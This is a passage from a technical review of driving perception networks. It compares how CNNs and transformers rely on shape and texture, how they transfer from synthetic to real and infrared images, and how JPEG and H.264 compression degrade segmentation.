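Heinert and colleagues also tested whether their scores predict robustness to reduced contrast, blurring, a filter that keeps only fine detail, random noise, and phase noise, which scrambles where patterns fall in the image. They did not include compression. The rank correlation between the shape-bias score and average robustness was 0.672 with 32 polygons in the texture images and 0.809 with 128. The individual scores they list reproduce the 0.809 figure, although they give 32 polygons as their default. The correlation with robustness was 0.762 for mIoU on diffused images alone and 0.504 for ordinary mIoU. They also tested a separate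 robustness score, which divides the average of the shape and texture results by the ordinary result. Its correlation with robustness was 0.951 for ImageNet classifiers but only 0.473 on Cityscapes, lower than that of ordinary mIoU.

The correlation of 0.809 is weaker evidence than it appears, because much of it reflects the gap between the eight transformers and the 14 other networks. Every transformer was more robust than every non-transformer. Within each group, the correlation calculated from the listed scores is about −0.3 for the transformers and about 0.5 for the other networks. Eight networks are too few to establish that the correlation reverses among transformers, but the results don't support using the score to choose between two of them.

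The most shape-biased networks also have a weakness that the average doesn't show. The three SETR networks withstood blurring best, keeping about 65% of their mIoU, but they kept only 15% to 19% under the filter that leaves fine detail, where every CNN did better. A safety case that cites a robustness result therefore needs to state which corruption was tested.

### Training on one cue at a time

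Removing texture from the test images shows what a trained network depends on. In *On the Influence of Shape, Texture and Color for Learning Semantic Segmentation*, Mütze, Grabowsky and colleagues (2024) instead asked how much a network can learn from each cue alone. They trained separate networks on images that contained only some of the cues, then tested them on ordinary Cityscapes images, or on greyscale ones if the network had trained without colour.

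To isolate shape, the researchers used diffused images and, separately, edge drawings. For texture, they cut out the areas belonging to each class, stitched them into mosaics of only road, only foliage and so on, and used these to fill random polygons. The network then had to label the polygons. For colour, they restricted a network to one pixel at a time, so it couldn't learn any spatial pattern.

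The CNN was DeepLabV3, the predecessor of DeepLabV3+, with a small ResNet-18 backbone and 15.9 million adjustable weights. SegFormer-B1 has 13.7 million. Both networks started training from random weights.

| Cues in the training images | CNN mIoU | SegFormer-B1 mIoU |
|---|---|---|
| All | 65.22 | 66.35 |
| All except colour | 64.21 | 64.47 |
| Shape and colour | 42.22 | 50.48 |
| Shape in greyscale | 27.86 | 39.01 |
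| Texture and colour | 20.10 | 31.88 |
| Texture in greyscale | 17.85 | 29.02 |
| Edge drawings | 13.38 | 11.31 |
| Colour of single pixels | 11.31 | not tested |

Colour matters little when shape and texture are both present, but it becomes valuable when texture is missing. The cues rank in nearly the same order for CNNs and transformers, and Mütze and colleagues conclude that both architectures extract information from them in much the same way.

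The sizes of the scores are harder to interpret, because each network was tested on images unlike those it had trained on. For the networks trained on edge drawings, converting the test images to edge drawings too raised the CNN's mIoU from 13.38 to 55.80 and SegFormer's from 11.31 to 54.81. The texture-filled polygons look even less like a street than diffused images do, so the gap between the shape and texture rows probably exaggerates the importance of shape.

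This also suggests that SegFormer's advantage over the CNN comes from a better tolerance of the change between training and test images, which would also fit the diffusion results of Heinert, Rottmann and colleagues. SegFormer scored 8 to 12 points higher after training on any of the diffused or texture-only images, but the two networks were almost equal when training and test images were of the same kind, as with the originals and the matched edge drawings. A preference for shape would not explain this pattern, since the gain was about as large for texture as for shape.

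Mütze and colleagues then looked at where in the image each cue helps. On Cityscapes, the network trained on shape and colour correctly labelled 56% of the pixels near object borders, while the network trained on texture and colour correctly labelled 37%. Away from the borders, the figures were 89% and 75%. The texture network did best on classes that cover large areas, such as road, buildings and vegetation.

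On CARLA, by contrast, the texture network scored higher inside objects, by 90% to 83%, and its mIoU was 56.51, compared with 20.10 for the Cityscapes texture network. CARLA draws its surfaces from a small set of distinctive textures, which makes texture an unusually reliable clue. Texture is therefore more useful to a network trained in the simulator than to one trained on real streets, so measuring how much one relies on texture doesn't show how much the other does.

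### Whether the architecture is the cause

The common claim that transformers rely less on texture predates these segmentation studies. Some of the early evidence in driving came from depth estimation, in which a network predicts the distance of every point in a single image. Bae, Moon and Im (2023), in *Deep Digging into the Generalization of Self-Supervised Monocular Depth Estimation*, trained networks on KITTI, a set of recordings from a car, and tested them on similar scenes turned into watercolours and pencil sketches, or repainted by style transfer. The figures are average errors as a fraction of the true distance, so lower is better.

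| Network | Weights (millions) | Original | Watercolour | Sketch | Style transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monodepth2 (CNN) | 14.8 | 0.115 | 0.170 | 0.196 | 0.435 |
| R-MSFM6 (CNN) | 3.8 | 0.112 | 0.194 | 0.217 | 0.394 |
| PackNet-SfM (CNN) | 128 | 0.111 | 0.174 | 0.204 | 0.379 |
| Vision transformer | 138 | 0.118 | 0.152 | 0.174 | 0.378 |

Bae and colleagues concluded that CNNs are strongly biased towards texture and transformers towards shape. But the transformer they tested was many times larger than two of the three CNNs. The third CNN, which was similar in size, matched the transformer almost exactly on style transfer, the most severe of the changes, though not on the watercolours or sketches. Size may account for part of the difference, but the comparison can't show how much.

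Network size is a less convincing explanation in the Cityscapes benchmark. The smallest SegFormer had a higher shape mIoU than any network with a convolutional backbone, and moving DeepLabV3+ from an 18-layer to a 101-layer ResNet hardly changed its shape mIoU. However, larger SegFormers did better on the diffused images than smaller ones.

The models in the benchmark also differ in training length and image size. According to the names of the downloaded models, SegFormer trained for 160,000 steps on crops of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, and DeepLabV3+ for 80,000 steps on crops half that size. SETR is a better comparison with DeepLabV3+ because it trained for the same number of steps on crops of about the same area, yet it had the highest shape-bias scores of all. The two still differ in backbone size.

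Pretraining is harder to rule out. The closest comparison in the benchmark is between Mask2Former models with ResNet and Swin backbones, all trained for 90,000 steps on Cityscapes. The Swin versions kept nearly half of their mIoU on diffused images, while the ResNet versions kept about a quarter. However, the Swin backbones had been pretrained on ImageNet-22k, which is much larger than the usual ImageNet. Heinert, Rottmann and colleagues avoided this problem by training from scratch, but they don't report matching their two networks in size or training schedule. Mütze and colleagues matched size but used different optimisers and training lengths for the two architectures.

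Augmentation, or randomly altering training images, can also change how much a network relies on texture. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2019) found that colour distortion, noise and blur substantially reduced the texture bias of ImageNet classifiers, while random cropping increased it. Replacing convolution with self-attention made no substantial difference in their experiments.

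Two comparisons in Heinert and colleagues' ImageNet results come closer to isolating the effect of architecture. The researchers trained a ResNet-101 and a vision transformer with the same images, number of passes and augmentation. When the training images were restyled as paintings, the ResNet had a shape-bias score of 0.670 and the transformer 0.769. When the images were cut up and shuffled, which favours texture, the scores were 0.104 and 0.325. The transformer scored higher both times, but changing the training data changed each network's score much more than switching architecture did.

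The other comparison uses CLIP, whose developers trained CNN and transformer encoders on the same collection of captioned images. All four transformers had higher shape-bias scores than any of the five CNNs, on both cue decomposition and cue conflict. The largest CNN, which needs roughly 64 times as much computation as a ResNet-50, scored 0.366 on cue conflict, while one of the smaller transformers scored 0.564. Architecture therefore has some effect on shape bias even when the training data is the same, at least for classifying single objects.

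With large-scale pretraining, a CNN can nevertheless keep more of its accuracy on diffused images than many transformers do. A large ConvNeXt, first trained on about two billion captioned images, kept 84% of its ImageNet accuracy, compared with 80% for a large vision transformer, 71% for a large Swin transformer and 33% for an ordinary ResNet-101. Burgert and colleagues also count ConvNeXt among the architectures that rely less on local shape.

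That result exposes the main gap in the Cityscapes ranking. Its large transformers are fairly modern, but its convolutional backbones are ResNets and HRNet, which are older designs, so differences in robustness could reflect the networks' age as well as their type. A fairer test would pair ConvNeXt and Swin backbones of equal size with the same decoder, give them the same pretraining and Cityscapes training, and then smooth the texture out of the test images.

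Without such a comparison, a developer cannot reliably predict from its architecture how a particular network will behave. In the 2024 diffusion experiment, replacing DeepLabV3+ with SegFormer raised the mIoU on mildly diffused images by 20 points, while changing a fifth of DeepLabV3+'s training images raised it by 35 points.

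## How architectures cope with the move from synthetic to real images

Diffusion and patch shuffling each change one cue in an otherwise familiar image. When a network trained on a video game is used in a real city, style changes along with many other things. Testing a synthetically trained network on real images is closer to the problem developers face, but the results are harder to trace to a cause.

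### What changes besides style

Researchers often divide the synthetic-to-real gap into two parts. *Self-Supervised Real-to-Sim Scene Generation* (2020) assigns texture, colour, lighting and reflectance to an "appearance gap", and the number, class, placement, pose and scale of objects to a "content gap". *Texture-Shape Bias Balancing for Robust Synthetic-to-Real Semantic Segmentation in Automotive NIR Imagery* (Stillger, Hamscher and colleagues, June 2026) lists more causes, including the sensor and the habits of the people who collect and label each dataset. All these differences separate GTA5, on which the study trained its networks, from RANUS, its test set of paired colour and near-infrared images from streets in and around Seoul.

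| Part of the gap | What changes from GTA5 to RANUS | Style? |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | Rendered surfaces and lighting give way to real ones | Yes |
| Sensor | Colour images give way to near-infrared ones | Yes, in this case |
| Geometry | Game models seen from various angles give way to real objects seen from a car | No |
| Scene content | Road covers about 47% of the pixels in GTA5, while the largest class in RANUS is vegetation, with about 34% | No |
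| Labelling | Schemes of 19 and 10 classes have to fit into 8 shared ones | No |

An infrared camera changes how bright each surface looks but not where it is, so it fits the definition of a style shift, whereas a lens that bends outlines would not. The two-part scheme separates appearance from shape less strictly. *Bridging the Sim2Real gap with CARE* (2023) counts differences between synthetic and real objects as part of appearance. Those differences could include the angular shapes that may have hurt transfer between Cityscapes and CARLA, even though restyling an object's surface would not correct its shape.

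Scene content can also affect measurements of style. After Stillger and colleagues converted GTA5 images to an infrared look, the images were still darker on average than real infrared ones. The conversion may have made surfaces too dark. But GTA5 also shows more road, which reflects near-infrared light less strongly than foliage does, so its images would be darker on average even if every surface looked right. The researchers considered the two effects hard to separate, which is a reason not to treat a difference in overall image statistics as a measure of style.

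### Adaptation and generalisation

Results also depend on whether the developer has real images from the target, meaning the place and camera where the network will work. Unsupervised domain adaptation uses unlabelled target images in training, while domain generalisation uses no target images. A shuttle operator who has filmed the route can adapt a network to it without labelling the footage, but a good result then applies only to that route. Showing that the network works on streets nobody has filmed requires a domain generalisation test.

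Published work doesn't always keep to this distinction. In *Domain Generalization for Semantic Segmentation*, Schwonberg and Gottschalk (2025) survey more than 40 methods for the synthetic-to-real case and point out that many borrow the look of real photographs from ImageNet or the web. They accept this as practical but object that it gives those methods an unfair advantage and avoids the original problem, since the network has in effect seen a substitute for the real world.

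### From a video game to an infrared camera

Near-infrared cameras record light just beyond what people can see. When they have their own lamps, their images look similar by day and by night. Carmakers mainly use these cameras to monitor people inside the car, and using them to view the road is still a research topic. Stillger and colleagues studied both uses. For the road scenes, they trained networks on either 2,960 game images or 2,796 real infrared images, and tested them on 976 other real infrared images. They trained each network three times for 60,000 steps and reported the median mIoU over the eight shared classes.

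The three networks were DeepLabV3+ with a ResNet-50 backbone, SegFormer with its largest backbone (MiT-B5), and Mask2Former with a large Swin transformer backbone. The first two backbones were pretrained on the standard ImageNet dataset and the third on ImageNet-22k, which is about ten times larger. The networks therefore differ in size and pretraining as well as architecture.

The researchers altered the game images in two ways. For infrared restyling, they used a diffusion model, an image generator that starts from noise and removes it step by step (unrelated to the edge-enhancing filter). They trained a small set of extra weights in the generator on 65 RANUS images so that it could redraw each game image in an infrared style. The generator can move or erase an object while the old label stays in place. Keser, Savkin and Tombari (2021), in *Content Disentanglement for Semantically Consistent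 Synthetic-to-Real Domain Adaptation*, found that earlier translation methods usually introduced such inconsistencies. To limit them, Stillger and colleagues gave the generator the outlines of the labelled areas, along with estimates of depth and surface direction. In the images of car interiors, the generator partly destroyed small items such as glasses when the outlines guided it only weakly.

Regional stylisation divides each image into 4, 8 or 16 irregular regions and gives each region a 25% or 75% chance of being repainted in the style of a random painting. The experiments also included repainting the whole image in one style. Infrared restyling counts as adaptation because it needs images from the target domain, whereas repainting on its own counts as generalisation.

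| Training images | DeepLabV3+ | SegFormer | Mask2Former |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real infrared | 66.99 | 62.55 | 73.48 |
| GTA5, unaltered | 21.57 | 28.14 | 58.95 |
| GTA5, infrared restyling | 44.95 | 41.84 | 55.26 |
| GTA5, whole image repainted | 41.59 | 40.53 | 61.91 |
| GTA5, regions repainted (best of six) | 41.06 | 37.59 | 62.07 |
| GTA5, infrared restyling and regions repainted (best of six) | 50.44 | 43.69 | 58.81 |

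When trained on unaltered game images, DeepLabV3+ scored 45 points lower than when trained on real images, SegFormer 34 points lower and Mask2Former 15 points lower. These gaps are far larger than the variation between repeated runs, which was usually within three points. Scores for different stylisation settings often differ by no more than that, so the study doesn't establish which setting is best.

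In Stillger and colleagues' results for Mask2Former on road scenes, infrared restyling lowered the score by almost four points compared with unaltered synthetic images, and none of the six combined versions reached the starting score. This contradicts their statement that every augmentation improved on unaltered synthetic images. Repainting without any target images raised the score by about three points. Infrared restyling may have lowered the score because Mask2Former already handled infrared images well, so the restyling helped little and the generator's mistakes still reduced accuracy.

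The researchers checked how much of the loss came from the change of camera by testing one copy of each network on the colour half of RANUS, which shows the same streets. After training on unaltered GTA5, DeepLabV3+ scored 37.85 on colour images and 21.98 on infrared ones. SegFormer scored 40.89 and 29.50, and Mask2Former 61.68 and 59.41. Roughly a third of the shortfall for DeepLabV3+ and SegFormer seems to come from the switch to infrared. This is an estimate because networks trained on real colour images might reach a different maximum score from those trained on real infrared ones.

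The CNN was only three points behind SegFormer on colour images, and it was almost seven points ahead on infrared after both networks had trained on their best restyled images. The study gives little support to ranking transformers above CNNs in general. Mask2Former did much better than the other two, but its larger backbone and larger pretraining set could account for that.

The choice of test images may have helped Mask2Former too. The original RANUS labels were inconsistent, so Stillger and colleagues corrected them and kept only images whose labels agreed by more than 80% with the output of a separate Mask2Former trained on Cityscapes. They did not use that output for training or scoring, but the filter probably removed some scenes that were difficult for such a network rather than badly labelled.

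### The share of the gap closed

The study's headline figure is that its method closes up to 63.6% of the synthetic-to-real gap on road scenes. Let S be the mIoU after training on unaltered synthetic images, A the mIoU after training on altered ones and R the mIoU after training on real ones. The share of the gap closed is

G = (A − S) / (R − S)

For DeepLabV3+ this gives

G = (50.44 − 21.57) / (66.99 − 21.57) = 28.87 / 45.42 = 63.6%

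DeepLabV3+ closed the largest share of its gap, followed by SegFormer at 45.2% and Mask2Former at 20.4%. But the improved DeepLabV3+ scored 50.44, still more than eight points below Mask2Former trained on unaltered game images. It was also 16.55 points below its own ceiling, while the improved Mask2Former was 11.57 points below its ceiling.

The reason becomes clear when the formula is written as

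G = 1 − (R − A) / (R − S)

If two networks finish at the same A and have the same ceiling R, the one with the lower S gets the higher percentage. Suppose both finish at 50 and could reach 70 with real images. A network that started at 20 has closed 60% of its gap, and one that started at 40 has closed 33%, although both would give a car the same accuracy.

Some of the losses behind a low starting score can also be easy to recover. DeepLabV3+ had lost about 16 points because of the change from colour to infrared images, and infrared restyling alone raised its share to 51.5%. The tests inside the car did not involve that change, and the best shares there were 28.4% for DeepLabV3+, 25.0% for SegFormer and 20.1% for Mask2Former. The 63.6% therefore partly reflects how unsuitable colour game images were for the infrared camera.

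For all these percentages, Stillger and colleagues picked each network's best training variant by its score on the real test images, which a developer without labelled real images could not do. For DeepLabV3+, choosing whole-image repainting instead would have closed 44% of the gap.

### Shape bias, people and small objects

Stillger and colleagues attribute their results to a better balance between texture and shape. They tested this explanation by applying cue decomposition to the RANUS infrared images. SegFormer fits the explanation, since its shape-bias score rose from 0.301 when trained on unaltered game images to 0.517 with its best training images. But the score of DeepLabV3+ fell from 0.430 to 0.388 while its mIoU more than doubled.

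Both parts of the DeepLabV3+ shape-bias score improved. Its mIoU rose from 11.6 to 21.3 on diffused images, where mostly shape remains, and from 3.2 to 7.1 on shuffled images, where mostly texture remains. Texture performance grew by a larger factor, so the score moved towards texture. The researchers suggest that the textures this CNN learned from restyled images were more useful on real infrared images. The version trained on real images fits this explanation. It had the highest mIoU on both ordinary and shuffled images (7.6 on shuffled) and the lowest shape-bias score of the three versions, 0.371.

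The shape-bias scores also depend on very low texture results. Two versions of Mask2Former trained on wholly repainted images had similar shape results, 41.7 and 43.3, but their shape-bias scores were 0.684 and 0.830. Most of that gap comes from the difference between their texture results, 4.0 and 2.1, on a test that both networks almost completely failed.

The results by class are more worrying for a driving system. The table compares unaltered game images with the best training images for each network.

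| Class | DeepLabV3+ | SegFormer | Mask2Former |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 27.0 → 84.7 | 52.1 → 79.2 | 89.8 → 91.0 |
| Vegetation | 12.5 → 72.8 | 7.5 → 54.2 | 76.4 → 82.8 |
| Vehicle | 49.7 → 70.2 | 44.8 → 54.3 | 86.4 → 86.8 |
| Object | 17.0 → 23.4 | 17.0 → 16.2 | 30.9 → 31.7 |
| Human | 0.2 → 1.7 | 0.2 → 0.1 | 20.4 → 14.4 |

Road, vegetation and sky accounted for about two thirds of DeepLabV3+'s average gain, and the network still could hardly detect people. Mask2Former, the only one of the three networks that had some ability to detect people, lost six points on them while its mIoU rose. A developer who chose the training method by mIoU would therefore have made Mask2Former worse at detecting pedestrians.

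The IoU scores for people are uncertain because people are so rare in these images. *Better than Average* (2026) reports that pedestrians make up 0.36% of the pixels in GTA5. In RANUS, people cover less than 0.04%, an average of about 400 pixels per image, or a square 20 pixels wide. A few missed pedestrians could move the IoU by several points. The results can't support a precise statement about how well these networks detect people, and they are not evidence that restyling makes the networks good at it.

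Older results on Cityscapes, where people are much more common, also show that the average can rise when the score for people does not. *Structured prototype regularization for synthetic-to-real driving scene parsing* (2026) reports an mIoU of 37.1 and an IoU of 59.4 for people for a network trained only on GTA5. Three adaptation methods from 2018 and 2019 raised the mIoU by 5.3 to 9.4 points but slightly lowered the IoU for people, to between 58.5 and 58.7. The best of them gained 38 points on road and 40 on cars.

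### DAFormer and the case for transformers

Hoyer, Dai and Van Gool (2021) made a better comparison of CNNs and transformers in *DAFormer*. They noticed that most research on adapting from GTA5 to Cityscapes still used DeepLabV2, an old CNN, and tested whether a newer architecture would do better. They pretrained every backbone on the usual ImageNet dataset and trained each network three times. The CNNs in the table below had ResNet-101 backbones, and SegFormer had MiT-B5.

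For adaptation they used self-training. A "teacher" copy of the network labels the real images, and a "student" copy trains on these labels as well as on the correct labels of the game images. The less confident the teacher is about an image, the less that image counts. After each step, the teacher's weights φ move slightly towards the student's weights θ:

φ ← αφ + (1 − α)θ

With α = 0.99, the teacher moves 1% of the way toward the student at each update, which keeps its labels steady. The last column of the table shows the gaps calculated by applying the gap formula to the published averages.

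| Network | GTA5 only | Adapted | Real labels | Adapted as a share of real | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabV2 | 34.3 | 54.2 | 72.1 | 75.2% | 52.6% |
| DeepLabV3+ | 31.0 | 53.7 | 75.6 | 71.0% | 50.9% |
| SegFormer | 45.6 | 58.2 | 76.4 | 76.2% | 40.9% |

DeepLabV3+ and SegFormer scored almost the same when trained on real labels, but SegFormer was nearly 15 points ahead when both were trained only on game images. This is stronger evidence for the transformer than anything in the infrared study, because the two networks had the same pretraining and similar scores with real labels. The table also confirms the weakness of the gap formula, since SegFormer had the highest score in every mIoU column but closed the smallest share of the gap.

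Hoyer and colleagues swapped SegFormer's backbone and decoder with those of DeepLabV3+ to find out which was responsible. The transformer backbone with the DeepLabV3+ decoder scored 56.8 after adaptation, while ResNet-101 with the SegFormer decoder scored 50.9. Most of the benefit therefore came from the backbone. They mention the texture bias of CNNs as a possible explanation but did not test it.

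Size and design also mattered within each family. With GTA5 alone, a ResNet-50 scored 29.3 and a ResNet-101 scored 36.9. After adaptation, ResNeSt-200, a deeper and more modern CNN, reached 56.9, which was better than the smallest transformer tested (50.8) and close to the largest (58.8). As a share of its own score with real labels, it was marginally ahead of the largest transformer. Without adaptation, it was ten points behind. The transformer's advantage was therefore clearest when training included no real images, and a strong CNN closed most of the gap once unlabelled real images were available.

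Training choices affected scores about as much as the choice of network. Raising the learning rate gradually at the start of training improved SegFormer's adapted score by 6.4 points and DeepLabV2's by 5.1, more than the four points that separate the two networks in the table. Self-training also tended to fail on rare classes. If bicycles first appeared late in the student network's training, the teacher network had already been labelling them as something else, and the student continued to train on those wrong labels. Whether this happened depended on the random order of the images. Hoyer and colleagues countered it by showing images with rare classes more often, which added 5.8 points.

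The final system, DAFormer, combined these measures with a new decoder and reached 68.3, compared with 57.5 for the best earlier method. More than half of the improvement came from trains, trucks and buses. The IoU for trains rose from 1.0 to 65.1, while the IoU for people rose from 70.7 to 72.2.

### Large pretrained backbones

*Domain Adaptive and Generalizable Network Architectures and Training Strategies* (Hoyer, Dai and Van Gool, 2023) later extended this approach from adaptation to generalisation, applying DAFormer and a successor, HRDA, to both. Trained without target images, HRDA reached 57.4 on Cityscapes, according to the survey by Schwonberg and Gottschalk.

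The survey collects results for networks trained on GTA5 and tested on ordinary colour images from three real-world datasets, Cityscapes, BDD100K and Mapillary. The table gives the method with the highest average for each backbone except EVA02.

| Backbone | Pretraining | Cityscapes | Average of three datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 45.7 | 44.7 |
| ResNet-101 | ImageNet | 48.5 | 48.0 |
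| ResNet-101 | CLIP | 55.7 | 54.7 |
| Swin-Large | ImageNet | 55.3 | 55.1 |
| MiT-B5 | ImageNet | 62.0 | 59.7 |
| Large vision transformer | DINOv2 | 71.8 | 68.3 |

(The survey's text gives 57.8 as the best average for MiT-B5, but its table lists 59.7.) The 2025 network in the last row scored 71.8 on Cityscapes without training on any Cityscapes images. That is higher than the 68.3 scored by DAFormer, the best network in 2021 that had adapted to Cityscapes.

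Each row of the table reflects a different method as well as an architecture, so the 7 to 12 point lead of transformers over ResNet-101 after the same ImageNet pretraining can't be attributed to architecture alone. The 59.7 for MiT-B5 came from a method that used an image generator to make the game images look photographic, while other methods with MiT-B5 averaged between 50.2 and 57.8. The effect of pretraining is equally hard to isolate. The 54.7 for ResNet-101 with CLIP came from a method that relied on several other large models, while a simpler method with the same backbone reached 49.3.

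The survey nevertheless makes a good case that large-scale pretraining caused the most recent jump. Progress with ResNet-101 had almost stopped, with a gain of 0.9 points since early 2023. The newer methods start from a model that already recognises a great variety of real images, and they change it as little as possible. SoRA, which produced the last row of the table, splits each weight matrix W into a sum of simple components,

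W = Σᵢ σᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ

where σᵢ is the strength of component i, and uᵢ and vᵢ are its directions. It trains only the weak components on GTA5 and leaves the strong ones alone, because its developers found that the strong ones hold the general knowledge.

This changes what a synthetic-to-real score means. The segmentation labels come from a game, but the backbone was trained on huge collections of real images, which very probably include streets. The result shows that developers can use synthetic examples to teach such a model to label roads, but not that a network can learn from a simulator what real roads look like. Schwonberg and Gottschalk's objection to borrowed photographs applies here on a much larger scale, although it doesn't matter to a developer who only wants an accurate network.

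Pretrained backbones have since become the normal starting point. *Causal-Tune* (2025) uses DINOv2 with a Mask2Former decoder by default, and *Spectral Invariant Fusion and Refinement for Domain Generalized Semantic Segmentation* (2026) combines DINOv2 with CLIP. *Exploring Probabilistic Modeling Beyond Domain Generalization for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) still includes a CNN, DeepLabV3+ with a ResNet-50, in its comparisons. Adaptation methods have also begun to use these backbones. *ICM* (2026) reports that MIC, a successor to DAFormer, became much stronger when DINOv3 replaced its MiT-B5 backbone, though the test involved adapting from Cityscapes to real images in bad weather and used no synthetic data.

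Stillger and colleagues did not test a DINOv2 backbone on an infrared camera, so these results don't show how it would perform there. The 71.8 on Cityscapes can't be compared directly with Mask2Former's 61.91 on RANUS, because the first averages 19 classes and the second 8. Mask2Former performed only slightly worse on infrared images than on colour ones, which makes it plausible that a large pretrained backbone would help on infrared, but this would need to be tested.

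Even in colour, the best scores depend heavily on the training and test datasets. SoRA's network scored 71.8 on Cityscapes and 61.3 on BDD100K, both of which consist of real driving images. The simulator used to produce the training data matters still more. FADA, another method built on DINOv2, averaged 66.1 after training on GTA5 and 48.6 after training on SYNTHIA, a smaller synthetic dataset with simpler rendering and different camera positions. The comparison is not exact because the SYNTHIA score covers 16 classes instead of 19, but the 17.5-point difference is too large for developers to assume that a result from GTA5 will hold for their own simulator.

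## What image and video compression does to perception

Compression leaves the streets in an image unchanged, unlike the move from a video game to a real city. An engineer can also set the compression strength exactly and score the network on the same frame before and after compression, so the effects are easier to trace. But no single figure can describe them, because they depend on the codec (the method of coding and decoding), its settings, the network and the size of the objects.

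### One block through JPEG

A JPEG encoder first converts each pixel's red, green and blue values into one brightness value and two colour values. People see fine detail in brightness better than in colour, so the encoder usually keeps only one pair of colour values for every two-by-two square of pixels. This step, called 4:2:0 subsampling, stores four pixels as six numbers instead of twelve, which halves the data before the main compression step. A red traffic light covering four by four pixels keeps all 16 brightness values but only about four samples of each colour value.

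The encoder then cuts each channel into blocks of eight by eight values, subtracts 128 from every value and applies the discrete cosine transform:

F(u,v) = ¼ C(u) C(v) Σₓ Σᵧ f(x,y) cos[(2x+1)uπ/16] cos[(2y+1)vπ/16]

f(x,y) is the value in column x and row y, counting from 0 to 7. C is 1/√2 when its index is 0, and 1 otherwise. The transform produces 64 coefficients, each of which is the strength of one wave pattern in the block. Higher values of u and v correspond to finer patterns, and F(0,0) is eight times the block's average value. The transform itself loses almost no information, since reversing it restores the pixels.

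Most of the loss comes from quantisation. The encoder divides each coefficient by a step size q and rounds the result to a whole number. The decoder can only multiply that number by q again:

F′ = q · round(F / q)

The table shows how this step changes four invented brightness coefficients. The common libjpeg software derives the step sizes, shown in brackets, from the JPEG standard's example table.

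| Pattern in the block | Original | Quality 90 | Quality 50 | Quality 10 | Quality 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average brightness | 205 | 204 (3) | 208 (16) | 240 (80) | 255 (255) |
| Gradual change from left to right | −70 | −70 (2) | −66 (11) | −55 (55) | 0 (255) |
| Coarse checks | 30 | 30 (3) | 32 (16) | 0 (80) | 0 (255) |
| Finer checks | 20 | 14 (14) | 0 (68) | 0 (255) | 0 (255) |

At quality 50, the finer checkerboard patterns have disappeared. They could have been the grain of the asphalt or part of a distant cyclist, and the encoder removes them either way. At quality 10, only the block's average and gradual change remain, and at quality 1 the block is a flat grey. The removed patterns are stored as zeros, which take up very little space and account for most of the saving in file size.

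Quantisation also adds features that weren't in the scene. At quality 10, the average brightness of a block can change only in steps of 10 grey levels out of 256, and at quality 1 in steps of about 32, so a road that gradually gets darker breaks up into flat patches with edges between them. A test record should state the software as well as the quality number, because the number is not a percentage and other software may use different tables.

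### Prediction between video frames

JPEG codes every image separately, while H.264, also called AVC, exploits the similarity between successive video frames. It stores an occasional keyframe in full. For each block in the frames in between, the encoder looks for a similar block in a frame it has already coded, records how far the block has moved and stores only the remaining difference. It transforms and quantises this difference much as JPEG does. *AdaptAV* reduced a set of driving images from about 286 GB to 4.2 GB with H.264.

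H.265 (HEVC) and H.266 (VVC) are later codecs with more flexible blocks and better prediction. VVC can approximate rotation and zooming, but Sakthi and colleagues point out that it still does this by shifting blocks of four by four pixels. This is poorly suited to fisheye lenses, because objects change shape as they cross the image.

The main setting in these codecs is the quantisation parameter (QP), which runs from 0 to 51 in H.264 and HEVC. A higher QP means stronger compression, whereas a higher JPEG quality setting means weaker compression. Raising QP by 6 roughly doubles the quantisation step size, so the step size at QP 40 is about ten times that at QP 20. The same QP can give different picture quality and file sizes in different codecs.

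Prediction also lets an error spread from one frame to the next. If part of an update arrives late or not at all, the decoder builds the following frames on a wrong image. In one H.264 example from Donnelly and colleagues, parts of a walking pedestrian from an earlier frame stayed visible, and the distortion obscured people crossing the road. Coding each frame separately prevents errors from spreading this way but needs more data for the same picture quality. A benchmark made of separately compressed still images can't reveal this kind of failure.

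### The 2024 study of 23 networks

Reich, Hahn and colleagues (2024), in *A Perspective on Deep Vision Performance with Standard Image and Video Codecs*, ran 23 published networks on compressed images without retraining them. For road scenes, they reported results for DeepLabV3 with three sizes of ResNet backbone on Cityscapes. These models largely kept their segmentation performance above JPEG quality 90. Below that, performance fell steadily as quality decreased, and relative mIoU was below 10% at quality 1.

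In one street image compressed at quality 60, the smallest network labelled a pole and some of the sidewalk as fence. At quality 20, it mislabelled large areas, including road, although the image still looked similar to the original. A person who checks compressed images by eye could therefore approve a setting at which the network already fails.

H.264 compression gave a similar curve. Performance changed little up to about QP 15, and above QP 40 the relative mIoU was under 40%. Larger backbones were slightly more robust to JPEG, but robustness to H.264 did not consistently increase with backbone size, and the middle-sized ResNet-50 lost the most performance.

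All these segmentation scores measure agreement with the network's own output on the uncompressed image. Reich and colleagues chose this method to separate the effect of compression from differences in ordinary accuracy. A network that misses a pedestrian both before and after compression therefore gets a perfect score for those pixels, and one that corrects a mistake it made on the uncompressed image gets a lower score.

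Suppose a network labels 80% of pixels correctly and compression changes its answer on 10% of all pixels. Agreement is then 90%, but accuracy could be anywhere from 70% to 90%, depending on which answers changed. The researchers compared agreement and accuracy for image classification and found the same general trend in both. They did not report this comparison for segmentation, so the "below 10%" figure shows how far agreement fell, not how accurate the network was.

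The study can't rank CNNs against transformers for segmentation, because all five of its segmentation networks have ResNet backbones. Its object detectors allow a closer comparison, since Faster R-CNN is convolutional, while DETR passes the features from a CNN backbone through a transformer. The researchers scored both by mean average precision (mAP), which rises when a detector finds more objects, places their boxes more accurately or gives fewer false alarms. With a ResNet-50 backbone, Faster R-CNN lost a smaller share of its mAP than DETR at JPEG qualities between 30 and 80.

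That result is evidence against the idea that adding a transformer makes a network more tolerant of compression. But the two detectors also differed in training and design. Faster R-CNN had a feature pyramid, which lets it detect objects using features at several resolutions, and DETR did not. The images were everyday photographs from the COCO dataset, so the result doesn't show which detector would do better on a road.

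Classifiers were much less sensitive, with only slight losses down to about quality 30. Reich and colleagues conclude that compressed images keep most of their global information but lead to local errors. A classifier can still recognise a street when the kerb is blurred, but a segmentation network has to find the kerb. Good classifier results on compressed photographs are therefore weak evidence that a segmentation network with the same backbone will handle compression well.

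### When the loss begins

Values such as quality 90 and QP 15 mark where a curve begins to fall noticeably, and smaller losses may start earlier. Tanaka, Harell and Bajić (2022), in *Does Video Compression Impact Tracking Accuracy?*, looked for the smallest detectable effect. They compressed uncompressed test videos with HEVC at eight QP values and ran a tracker that detects objects in each frame and links them over time. Their score was

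MOTA = 1 − (misses + false detections + identity switches) / true objects

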